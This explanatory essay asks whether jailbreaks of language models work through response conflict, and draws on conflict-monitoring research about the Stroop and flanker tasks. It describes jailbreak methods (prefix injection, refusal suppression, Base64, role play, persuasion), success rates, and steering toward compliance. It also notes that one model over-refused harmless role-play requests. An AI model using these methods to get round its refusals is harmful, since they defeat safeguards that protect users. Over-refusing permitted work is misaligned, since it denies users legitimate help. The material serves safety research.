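# Are jailbreaks unresolved conflicts inside a language model? A test against conflict-monitoring research

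## Jailbreaks, refusals and four ways a refusal can fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. They take many forms, including role play, appeals to authority, encoded text and odd demands about the format of the reply. Developers train their models to resist known jailbreaks, but attackers find new ones.

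One explanation of why jailbreaks work is that some parts of the network push towards refusing, others push towards helping or continuing the text, and the attack makes the second group prevail. Psychologists call a similar competition in people response conflict. According to conflict-monitoring theory, the brain measures the conflict between competing responses and signals for more control, which suggests that a similar mechanism might help models resist jailbreaks. But a refusal can also fail without any conflict, such as when no part of the model identifies the request as harmful. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces a sentence.

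### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such steps. Each step uses all the text so far, including the words the model has just produced, so the opening phrase of a reply affects the probabilities of every later token.

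Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the result is a system that continues documents. Asked a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since lists of questions are common too. Instruction training then makes it respond to requests. Safety training uses the judgements of human raters, or of other models, to make refusals more likely when a request is harmful. None of this installs a separate gate. A refusal is a continuation like any other, one that training has made probable after certain kinds of request. (Many companies do add gates, in the form of filters that screen the input and output from outside the model.)

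### Layers, heads and features

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, around thirty in the smaller open models. At every token position the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

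An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, it might carry the subject of a request forward to where the reply begins. The feed-forward block transforms the information already at a position. After the last layer, the model computes its scores for the next token from the final vector. Because the components mostly add their outputs to the vector at each position, a researcher can examine what any one of them contributed.

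The vector's contents are harder to interpret. Much of the vector seems to consist of features, which are properties of the text that the network has learned to represent, often as directions in the space of possible vectors. The further the vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. One such direction, the refusal direction, largely determines whether a model refuses.

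Research on jailbreaks often uses three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Steering adds to or subtracts from the activity while the model runs. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used a probe to steer. In the simplest version, they took the weights *w* of a probe for jailbreak success and added α*w* to the activity vector *h* at each position to make compliance more likely, or subtracted it to make compliance less likely. If the strength α is too large, steering damages everything the model does, so they chose settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test the least.

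### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The contest explanation goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), written before researchers had applied most of these tools to jailbreaks. The paper proposed two causes of failure. *Competing objectives* arise when a prompt makes what the model learned in pretraining and instruction training conflict with what it learned in safety training. *Mismatched generalization* arises when a prompt lies outside what safety training covered but well within the model's other abilities.

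They traced the competition to the training objective itself. The method behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds, maximises roughly this:

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The developer sets the weights β and γ. Safety is part of the reward, so training trades it off against the other two terms from the start. Larger models have the same objective, so Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to fix the problem.

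The researchers tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test set had 32 harmful requests from the developers' adversarial testing, and they labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

Two attacks illustrate competing objectives. In prefix injection, the prompt asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase that a refusal rarely follows in ordinary text. The instruction seems innocent, and once the model has written the phrase, its tendency to continue text in the usual way makes a refusal less likely. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests under this attack, and two when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. In refusal suppression, the prompt forbids the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 answered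 eight requests under this attack, and none when the researchers reversed the rules. These controls show that the particular wording matters, but they are small. The prefix result rests on a difference of five requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none of the 32 under prefix injection.

The main example of mismatched generalization was Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Large models learn it in pretraining, but safety training probably contains little of it. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of 32 requests and Claude answered 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, and most of its other replies were unclear because it could not follow encoded instructions at all. GPT-4 and Claude were more vulnerable because they could follow them.

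When only the request was encoded in Base64, GPT-4 answered just three requests. This suggests that the encoding doesn't work purely by hiding the harm in the request, because the form of the reply would then hardly matter. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written guides refusal, which suggests that a model can fail to detect harm in a prompt and still detect it in its own reply.

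The strongest attacks combined techniques. The best one, which drew on both causes, got answers to 30 of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 26 from Claude, and each model answered every request under at least one attack. The researchers also tried the top three attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing them, and at least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Targeted training had helped only against the attacks it targeted. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request put in the same role-play prompt, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role-play format rather than the harmful content.

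All of this evidence is behavioural. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals and wrote that they were "limited to indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Competing *objectives* come from training, but competing *responses* would have to be active together during a particular reply. A model trained on competing objectives can still process a given prompt without refusal becoming active. Prefix injection might override an active refusal, or it might change the context so that refusal never becomes active. Base64 might hide the harm from the model, or the model might decode the request and represent the harm but lack any learned connection between that representation and refusal.

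The same doubt applies to milder attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which adopts both causes, classifies claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives because they appeal to the model's helpfulness. These claims could just as well work by making the request look benign, in which case the model would have failed to recognize that the request was harmful.

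### How often current models still yield

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the model complies. This rate depends heavily on what researchers count. The 2023 experiments, which found near-total success, counted a success if any one of many attacks worked. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, instead divides confirmed jailbreaks by all attempts, and counts a jailbreak as confirmed only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classify the output as harmful.

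By that stricter count, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, yielded in 8.19% of 15,652 attempts, compared with 2.72% for its predecessor Fable 5 and 5.76% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attempts covered 7,826 harmful requests, each attacked once by an attacker model that searched through variations and learned from the replies, and once with a single persuasive rewording. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so part of its higher rate may be due to a better attacker.

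The pattern of success across attack types has changed a good deal since 2023. Fixed disguises such as encodings, split-up words and stock role play succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasion alone still succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% of the full search. These figures describe whole products, so they don't establish that developers have fixed mismatched generalization but not competing objectives. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that block some biology and cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 returned no reply to over 40% of the search attempts. A blocked attack may not have tested whether the model itself would refuse.

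Other companies' models vary more widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched in July for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain. They combined known techniques at random and found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater capability alone does not seem to make a model resistant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported only a weak correlation between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097). That fits the prediction about scale, but it does not show what happens inside a model when an attack succeeds.

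### Four accounts of a failed refusal

A refusal can fail in at least four ways, which should look different inside the model. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to measure whether the model represents the request as harmful, whether refusal and compliance are each active at the output, and when each of these appears. Each measurement needs to be compared with results for the same request without the jailbreak, which the model refuses, and for a similar but harmless request, which it answers.

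In **response competition**, the model represents the harm before it writes a word, and refusal and compliance are both active, but compliance is stronger. In a trivial sense this is true of every reply, because the formula for next-token probabilities makes all tokens compete and gives each of them some chance. The account is therefore informative only if refusal is well above its level for a harmless request. It then predicts that weakening only the components behind compliance will make the model refuse. But if the model refuses by default whenever no other response is strong, weakening compliance would create a refusal that was not there before, so the researcher also has to measure refusal before intervening.

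Under **missed recognition**, refusal and compliance don't conflict, because the model understands the request well enough to answer it but never represents it as harmful. Refusal stays about as weak as it is for a harmless request. Strengthening the representation of harm should restore the refusal, since the path from harm to refusal is intact. Weakening compliance should make the answer vaguer or less coherent, unless the model falls back on refusing.

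A **blocked link** looks like missed recognition from the outside, but a probe finds the harm clearly represented inside the model, perhaps as clearly as for the plain request. Refusal is still weak at the output because the signal is lost somewhere in between. Strengthening the harm representation before the break should therefore have little effect on refusal. Restoring the signal after the break should bring refusal back, for example by giving the affected attention heads the activity they show on the plain request.

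In **late recognition**, the model does not represent the harm at the first word of its reply, and it starts to comply. It represents the harm some tokens later, perhaps because the reply itself now spells it out. Supplying the harm signal before the first word should restore an ordinary refusal, but supplying it halfway through should do less, because refusal must then overcome the tendency to continue the answer. From that point on, late recognition becomes response competition, so a researcher who looked only at the later tokens would mistake it for a case that had been response competition from the start.

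| Account | Is harm represented? | Is refusal active at the output? | Is compliance active? | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response competition | Yes, before the reply starts | Yes, but weaker than compliance | Yes, at the same time | Weakening compliance |
| Missed recognition | No | Hardly | Yes, unopposed | Strengthening the representation of harm |
| Blocked link | Yes, before the reply starts | Hardly | Yes, unopposed | Restoring the signal between harm and refusal |
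| Late recognition | Only after the reply has begun | Only after the reply has begun | Yes, from the first word | Supplying the harm signal before the first word |

The table omits steering the model towards refusal at the output, because a strong enough push should produce refusals under all four accounts and so cannot distinguish them. When Kirch and colleagues steered models away from compliance, they cut harmful answers about as much as extra safety training would have. Such steering is useful as a defence, and the result shows that the activity they changed has a causal role, but it does not show why the refusal had failed.

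Real cases will also be less clear-cut than the rows. A model can represent harm weakly and also activate refusal weakly, and whether that counts as poor recognition or a lost contest is partly a matter of degree. The practical way to decide is to compare interventions of similar size and see which one changes the model's behavior most.

One account may not fit every jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models of up to about eight billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether an attack would succeed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For attack types included in training, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. For an attack type left out of training, it often fell below 50%. They conclude that different attacks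 work through different mechanisms. The probes might also have failed on new attack types because they had learned the surface style of the attacks in their training data, so the result is only suggestive, but it is enough reason to score each attack separately.

The accounts also differ in what could be detected by a conflict monitor, a component that measures conflict and signals when more control is needed. In response competition, two responses compete from the start, while in late recognition they compete only once the reply is under way. With a blocked link, the responses do not compete, but a monitor could still detect the mismatch between a strong representation of harm and an unopposed tendency to comply. With missed recognition, the monitor would have nothing to detect.

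## The conflict-monitoring model of the Stroop and flanker tasks

The idea of a conflict monitor comes from experiments in which people follow an instruction while something else prompts a different response. The best known is the Stroop task, which dates from 1935. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. On a congruent trial, the word and the ink agree ("red" in red ink). On an incongruent trial, they disagree ("red" in green ink), and people respond more slowly and make more mistakes. The usual explanation is that reading is so well practised that it happens automatically, so the word and the ink activate different answers, and the correct one has the weaker pathway.

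In the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974, participants identify the middle letter in a row of five, for example by pressing one button for S and another for H. The row SSSSS is congruent, while SSHSS is incongruent because the outer letters, or flankers, correspond to the wrong button. Incongruent rows also produce slower responses and more errors, because people cannot confine their attention perfectly to the middle letter, even though they have no lifelong habit of responding to flankers.

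The Stroop task resembles response competition in a language model. Reading the word corresponds to helping or continuing the text, and naming the ink colour corresponds to refusing, which the model learned later and has practised much less. But Stroop participants know the instruction and can see the ink clearly, so the task has no counterpart to a jailbreak that hides the harm in a request.

### How does a system know when to apply control?

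By the late 1990s, psychologists had detailed theories of how people favour the ink colour over the word in the Stroop task. These theories describe control as a top-down bias that strengthens whatever processing the task requires. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that the theories hardly explained what triggers control, which left it as a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in.

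The conflict-monitoring model was meant to explain what recruits control, what adjusts it during a task and what withdraws it once practice has made the task easy. People seem to adjust control according to how they are performing, rather than settling it all in advance. Stroop interference, the extra time that incongruent trials take, is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, and people slow down after making an error.

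Botvinick and colleagues looked for this signal by considering what control is for. One of its main purposes is to prevent interference, which can occur wherever two pathways meet in a brain that processes many things in parallel. If interference occurs anyway, control is probably too weak. Consistent with this, weakening the input that favours ink naming in a simulated Stroop task increased the conflict between the two answers. A monitor could therefore work without understanding the task, just by measuring conflict and passing the result to the systems that apply control.

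### Measuring conflict

Botvinick and colleagues define conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. To quantify it, they started from three criteria that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had set out by 1960. A measure of conflict should rise with the strength of the competing responses and with their number, and it should be highest when the responses are equally strong.

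They chose Hopfield energy, which John Hopfield had defined in 1982 for networks of units that excite or inhibit one another. Up to a constant factor, it is:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ, summed over every pair of units i and j

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. In these networks, units for incompatible responses inhibit each other, so the weight between them is negative. If the weight between two such units is −1, the energy is a₁ × a₂, which is zero unless both units are active.

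A more familiar candidate is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two responses, entropy is one bit when they are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The table compares the two measures on four invented cases. In each pair, the first number is the activity of a compliance unit and the second is that of a refusal unit. The probabilities used to calculate entropy come from the softmax, the formula language models use to turn scores into probabilities.

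| Compliance, refusal | Energy | Entropy (bits) | Entropy × mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.893 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.10 |

Energy meets all three of Berlyne's criteria. The first two rows have the same total activity, but the second has more energy because its two responses are equally active. The third row has the most energy because both responses are strong. Adding a third response unit at 0.5 to the second row would create three conflicting pairs instead of one and raise the energy from 0.25 to 0.75.

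Entropy fails the first criterion. It is almost identical in the third row, where a strong refusal narrowly loses, and in the fourth, where neither response is more than faintly active. The reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount *c* to both scores multiplies every term by exp(c), which then cancels:

exp(z₁ + c) / [exp(z₁ + c) + exp(z₂ + c)] = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)]

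Berlyne recognized that strength matters, so he multiplied the entropy by the average activity of the competing responses. This product ranks the four cases in the same order as energy does (last column). Botvinick and colleagues preferred energy because it is computed directly from the units' activities, whereas entropy requires extra assumptions about how to convert activities into probabilities.

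Berlyne's correction would not work on a language model's output scores, because they have no natural zero. Adding five to every score would leave the model's text unchanged, so the average score does not measure how strongly the model tends toward any response. Entropy over the whole vocabulary shows whether two tokens are strong compared with all the others, but it also rises when a model has many equally good ways to begin a helpful answer. A test for response competition therefore needs a measurement of refusal from inside the network.

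### The loop from conflict to control

Botvinick and colleagues attached a conflict unit to existing networks and recorded its activity in their first set of simulations. In the second set, they let the unit adjust control.

The flanker network has letter units for the left, centre and right of the row, and two response units that inhibit each other. Three attention units, one for each position, strengthen the processing of the letters there. Activity spreads through the network in small steps, or cycles, with some random noise, until one response unit reaches a threshold. The number of cycles serves as the reaction time. The researchers summed the energy over all the cycles of a trial and used the total to set the level of control for the next trial:

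C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)[αE(t) + β]

C(t) is the level of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The parameter α determines how strongly conflict affects control, and β is the level control drifts towards when there is no conflict. The parameter λ, between zero and one, determines how much of the previous level of control carries over. If conflict stayed the same on every trial, control would settle at αE + β.

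The flanker simulation used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. Control was the input to the centre attention unit, and the two side units shared the rest of a total input of 3. In an invented example, control starts at 1.5. A trial with a conflict of 0.3 raises it to 1.95, leaving about 0.52 for each side unit, while a trial with a conflict of 0.05 lowers it to 1.40, leaving 0.80 for each. A high-conflict trial therefore narrows attention during the next trial, and the simulation reproduced the finding that flankers interfere less after an incongruent trial.

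The Stroop simulation used λ = 0.95, so control changed slowly and built up over a block. In different blocks, 12.5%, 25% or 37.5% of the trials were incongruent. Interference shrank as incongruent trials became more common, as it does in people. A third simulation modeled simple choices between two stimuli, where people become slower and more accurate for a few trials after an error. Here α was negative, so conflict reduced an input that normally holds both responses close to the threshold. As a result, the network took longer to respond and made fewer mistakes.

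The theory is attractive because one short equation covers three different findings. However, the researchers chose λ, α and β separately for each task, and in the Stroop simulation they used the energy at the moment of response instead of the total. They report that the general pattern of results did not depend on the exact parameters. They also decided in advance what control would act on (the ink pathway in one task, the centre of the row in another and readiness to respond in the third), so the monitor determined only how much control to apply.

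### Evidence from the anterior cingulate cortex

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that this monitoring happens in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans had shown activity there when people override a habit (as in the Stroop task), choose among several acceptable responses, or make mistakes. Responses can compete in all three situations, and they can compete even when none is wrong. When the researchers gave a word-recognition network only the letters FI, it activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE together, and conflict rose higher and lasted longer than when the network received a whole word.

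One alternative was that the region only detects errors. To test this, some of the same researchers had scanned people as they watched a sequence of letters and pressed a target button whenever an X followed an A. This happened on 70% of trials, so participants came to expect the target response after any A and to associate it with any X. Conflict therefore arose when an A was followed by another letter or an X was preceded by one other than A. The same part of the cingulate was active when people made errors and when they responded correctly to these conflicting pairs, so the activity did not require an error.

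Another possibility was that the region applies control instead of detecting the need for it. A flanker experiment tested the two ideas against each other. People focus more narrowly on the middle letter after an incongruent trial, so if the next trial is also incongruent, control is strong and conflict is weak. After a congruent trial, control is weaker and the flankers cause more conflict. Cingulate activity was higher on incongruent trials that followed congruent ones, when conflict was high and control was weak. (One sentence in the 2001 paper gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts the paper's prediction and later summary.) In a Stroop experiment, activity on incongruent trials was similarly higher when those trials were rare.

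The theory also offers an explanation for the error-related negativity, an electrical signal recorded at the scalp when people make a fast mistake. The signal usually begins as the muscles start to move and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. In the flanker network, errors occur when random noise gives the wrong response a head start. The network keeps processing the letters after the wrong response has crossed the threshold, so the correct response becomes active before the wrong one has faded. Conflict therefore peaks just after an error, whereas on correct incongruent trials it peaks before the response.

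Recordings of muscle activity fit this account. When people correct a mistake, the wrong and right movements often overlap, and the error-related negativity coincides with the overlap. In an experiment that made participants wait two seconds before responding, which would give any competition time to resolve, errors produced no such signal. But the interpretation remains open. Badre (2024) notes in *Cognitive Control*, a review of the field, that the signal may instead reflect a mismatch between the intended and actual response, or a difference between the expected and actual outcome.

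### Is the cingulate really a conflict monitor?

Much of this evidence is correlational, and the correlations have other possible causes. Incongruent trials take longer, and activity in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, rises with reaction time. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* argues that a simple comparison of incongruent and congruent trials therefore confounds conflict with time. The kind of conflict involved is also uncertain. According to *The loci of Stroop effects*, a review, the cingulate appeared to be more active for congruent colour words than for rows of repeated letters. A congruent word and its ink call for the same answer, so competition between answers cannot explain the difference. The review instead discusses a conflict between the tasks of reading the word and naming its colour, which arises because any word prompts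 people to read, even when reading would give the right answer.

Studies of brain damage provide a stronger test. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) examined 176 patients with a stroke or tumour on one side of the brain. The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours of 112 incongruent words. Their scores depended on areas at the side of the left frontal lobe, and the researchers found no sign that cingulate damage affected them. The same method did link the cingulate to a different test, in which patients listed words beginning with S, so the sample could reveal an effect of cingulate damage.

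The result counts against the idea that people need the cingulate to perform the Stroop task. It is weaker evidence about whether they need it to adjust control from one trial to the next. Every word was incongruent, so conflict was high throughout, and the patients could have set their level of control at the start and left it there. The undamaged side of the brain might also have compensated. In reply to the first objection, Cipolotti and colleagues argue that a region that either applies or adjusts control should affect overall performance. On compensation, they mention a study of 15 patients with surgical lesions on both sides, in which larger cingulate lesions were associated with worse Stroop scores.

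Smaller studies have measured the adjustments directly. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, tested six patients on a card-sorting task with two conflicting rules. In those with substantial cingulate damage, conflict impaired performance by a normal amount, and they adapted to it normally. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, abolished the adaptation but didn't change how much conflict impaired performance. Sheth and colleagues had reported in 2012 that surgical lesions of the cingulate abolished adaptation. However, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015), in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that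 practice may have caused the loss of adaptation.

The second half of the loop, from monitoring to control, also has mixed support. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* reports an experiment in which people sometimes had to cancel a response they were about to make. Medial frontal activity during successful cancellations correlated with prefrontal activity afterwards, as the theory predicts. However, medial frontal activity during errors showed no such correlation, and many other regions also showed the correlation on successful trials.

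Together, these findings make it unlikely that the cingulate contains a single, indispensable conflict monitor. The brain could still compute conflict in several places, as recordings from individual neurons suggest. Early recordings from the cingulate of monkeys failed to find conflict signals. Yao and Vanduffel (2024), in *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, found them in the frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze. The signals appeared about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused the conflict, and only 20 to 30 milliseconds after the neurons' first visual response. In humans, *Conflict monitoring mechanism at the single-neuron level* (2018) describes recordings from 12 patients who performed an emotional Stroop task with faces. The firing rates of neurons in the lower part of the anterior cingulate reflected the conflict on the current trial.

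More recent recordings suggest that the brain represents conflict in more detail than the 2001 model does. Badre describes an experiment with electrodes inside the human brain, in which researchers could detect conflict within each of three tasks, but the signal for conflict in one task did not indicate conflict in the others. In another experiment, some neurons in the medial frontal cortex responded to conflict in a particular task, and others to a particular kind of conflict across tasks. When a trial combined two kinds of conflict, their patterns of activity added together. A pattern that identifies the kind of conflict could indicate what control should act on, as well as that more control is needed, which is all a single number like E can indicate. Botvinick and colleagues had left this possibility open.

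Some rival theories give the cingulate a broader role. In outcome-prediction models, it learns what usually follows an action and responds when something else happens. Errors are usually rare, and incongruent trials often are too, so surprise could explain many of the same scan results. But rarity alone does not explain the letter experiment, where pairs with neither an A first nor an X second were as rare as the conflicting pairs but produced less activity. An outcome-prediction model could still fit this result if the correct button was more surprising on the conflicting pairs. The theories are also partly compatible, since Botvinick and colleagues already described conflict as one of several events to which the cingulate responds.

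The expected value of control is a more general theory, which treats control as a decision in which people weigh the likely benefits of more control against the mental effort. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021) argue in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* that errors, conflict and rewards all influence this decision and that each can lead to several kinds of adjustment. In one experiment, people judged the colour of moving dots while ignoring the direction of movement. The prospect of a reward mainly made them more sensitive to the colour, whereas a trial with high conflict mainly made them better at suppressing the movement. Conflict is useful information in this theory, but it does not determine the response by itself. The same would be true of a language model, since a borderline request can create conflict whether the right response is to refuse or to help.

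### What carries over to a transformer

Cipolotti and colleagues cite language models as evidence against the whole framework. These models can hold complex conversations, yet their architecture contains no separate controller and nothing that detects when control is needed, so complex behaviour requires neither. That point is fair, but a system that works without a monitor may still fail in ways that a monitor could prevent, and some jailbreaks may be failures of this kind.

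Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theory is circular. Whether two actions conflict depends on the goal as well as on which units inhibit each other, so a useful conflict signal would already contain the knowledge that the controller is supposed to work out. For refusals, people can supply part of this knowledge from outside the network. Developers have decided that a model should refuse certain requests, so a researcher can define refusing and complying with such a request as incompatible.

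Several parts of the Stroop network have rough counterparts in a transformer. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks form the competing pathways, and the scores of typical opening words can stand in for the response units. Instructions in the prompt bias processing much as the task units do. But the competition unfolds quite differently.

The Stroop network has a reaction time because its units settle over a variable number of cycles. A transformer sends the vector at each token position through a fixed sequence of layers once, so a close decision takes no more steps than an easy one. Researchers therefore cannot look for conflict in slower responses and have to rely on probabilities or internal activity. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can use more tokens on some requests, but this may be because the question is difficult rather than because two responses conflict.

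A transformer also lacks explicit mutual inhibition. The softmax makes tokens compete for probability, but raising one token's score does not lower another's. Refusal and compliance can both be strong in the residual stream without weakening each other. A later layer may have learned to suppress one of them, but the architecture does not require it. The network therefore has no built-in weights wᵢⱼ between responses, and a researcher must choose which activities to multiply before applying the energy formula. The choice matters because a language model almost always has several acceptable next words, much like the network that received only FI. A general measure of conflict would therefore be high during much ordinary writing.

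The closest thing to settling in a language model happens between tokens, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. A compliant opening therefore makes more compliance likely, as in prefix injection. In the flanker task, by contrast, the letters stay the same whatever the participant does, so further processing after a mistake favours the correct response. If a model recognised a harmful request only after it had started to comply, conflict would peak after the response had begun, as in the error-related negativity, but the wrong response might still be gaining strength.

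A standard transformer also lacks the loop itself. It has no variable like C(t) that stores a level of control and rises after conflict, and ordinary use does not change its weights. Anything that carries over from one request to the next has to pass through the context. Besides the visible words, this includes internal activity at earlier positions, which attention heads at later positions can use. A trace of earlier conflict could therefore influence a later reply even if it isn't visible in the text, but only if training has taught the model to use such traces.

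## Conflict adaptation in people and the dispute over its cause

In people, conflict on one trial seems to affect the next. Incongruence slows people less and causes fewer mistakes when the previous trial was also incongruent. *Optimizing the Use of Information* (Gratton, Coles and Donchin, 1992) first reported this pattern, in a flanker task. Psychologists call it conflict adaptation, the Gratton effect or, more neutrally, the congruency sequence effect. The term "conflict adaptation" implies that people are adapting to conflict, and researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether that explanation is right.

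### Computing the Gratton effect

Congruent (C) and incongruent (I) rows of letters came equally often and in random order, which gives four sequences of previous and current trial (CC, CI, IC and II). After an incongruent row, people were faster and made fewer errors on incongruent rows, but were slower and made more errors on congruent ones. In the plot that Botvinick and colleagues reproduce, average reaction times range from roughly 290 to 375 milliseconds and error rates from about 6% to 11%.

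The effect is the difference between two differences:

Gratton effect = (CI − CC) − (II − IC)

The first bracket is the interference after a congruent trial, and the second is the interference after an incongruent one. If the previous trial does not affect interference, the result is zero. The table applies the formula to two experiments from *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds* (Schmidt and Weissman, 2014). After a brief display of distracting arrows or words, participants responded to an arrow's direction in one experiment and to a direction word in the other.

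| | Arrows, time (ms) | Arrows, errors (%) | Words, time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 413 | 1.40 | 488 |
| CI | 498 | 7.04 | 585 |
| IC | 428 | 0.98 | 500 |
| II | 492 | 3.92 | 572 |
| Interference after congruent (CI − CC) | 85 | 5.64 | 97 |
| Interference after incongruent (II − IC) | 64 | 2.94 | 72 |
| Gratton effect | 21 | 2.70 | 25 |

The formula needs all four sequences because people may slow down after any difficult trial. Such slowing adds the same amount to IC and II, so it cancels out. Rearranging the terms as (CI − II) + (IC − CC) separates the effect on incongruent trials from the effect on congruent trials. With arrows, incongruent trials were 6 milliseconds faster after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one, while congruent trials were 15 milliseconds slower. With words, the two differences were 13 and 12 milliseconds.

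Conflict monitoring predicts both parts because attention narrows after an incongruent trial, which weakens the distractors whether they would have hindered or helped the response. Some brain scans fit this explanation. Ritz and colleagues describe a Stroop experiment with faces as targets, in which high-conflict trials were followed by less interference and by more activity in a brain area that processes faces.

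Gratton and colleagues instead proposed that people can respond early, using information from the whole row, or later, after focusing on the middle letter. An earlier flanker study, *Pre- and Post-Stimulus Activation of Response Channels*, supports this distinction. The fastest responses were guesses, and the slowest were mostly right for every row. Responses of intermediate speed were wrong more often than chance on incongruent rows, which suggests that people were responding to the flankers.

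In this theory, people choose between the two ways of responding based on how useful they expect the flankers to be. After a congruent row, they expect the flankers to help again, so they respond early. Gratton's (1991) dissertation, *Optimizing the use of information*, reports that arbitrary signals could also change interference very quickly. In this theory, then, expectation triggers control, and no component has to measure conflict.

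### Do repeated letters explain it?

A more radical objection is that attention doesn't change at all. With only two letters and two buttons, the four sequences differ in how much of the previous trial they repeat:

| Sequence | Possible examples | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| CC | HHHHH, then HHHHH or SSSSS | Everything or nothing |
| CI | HHHHH, then SSHSS or HHSHH | Only the middle letter or only the flankers |
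| IC | SSHSS, then HHHHH or SSSSS | Only the middle letter or only the flankers |
| II | SSHSS, then SSHSS or HHSHH | Everything or nothing |

According to the feature-integration account, developed by Bernhard Hommel and others, people store the features of a stimulus and their response to it as a single memory. When one feature recurs, they recall the rest. This doesn't slow the response if all the features repeat or none do, but after a partial match, the recalled features conflict with the current ones and the response is slower. Partial matches occur only when an incongruent trial follows a congruent one (CI) or the reverse (IC).

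This is enough to produce the effect. Suppose congruent trials take 400 milliseconds, incongruent trials take 460, and a partial match adds 20 to either. The averages are then 400 for CC, 480 for CI, 420 for IC and 460 for II. The formula gives 80 − 40 = 40 milliseconds, although attention stayed the same.

In 2003, Ulrich Mayr, Edward Awh and Paul Laurey tested a related idea, that exact repetitions speed up responses and occur only in CC and II sequences. In their flanker task with arrows, II trials were faster than CI trials only when the II trial exactly repeated the one before. In a second experiment, they alternated between left–right and up–down arrows so that no stimulus could repeat, and the effect was again absent.

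Bugg (2008) repeated the first experiment with 62 students. When the target arrow was the same as on the previous trial, interference fell from 160 milliseconds after congruent trials to 63 after incongruent ones. When the target changed, the Gratton effect was not significant. In *When the Ignored Gets Bound*, repeating only the flankers was enough to produce a similar pattern, and the Gratton effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for flanker repetition.

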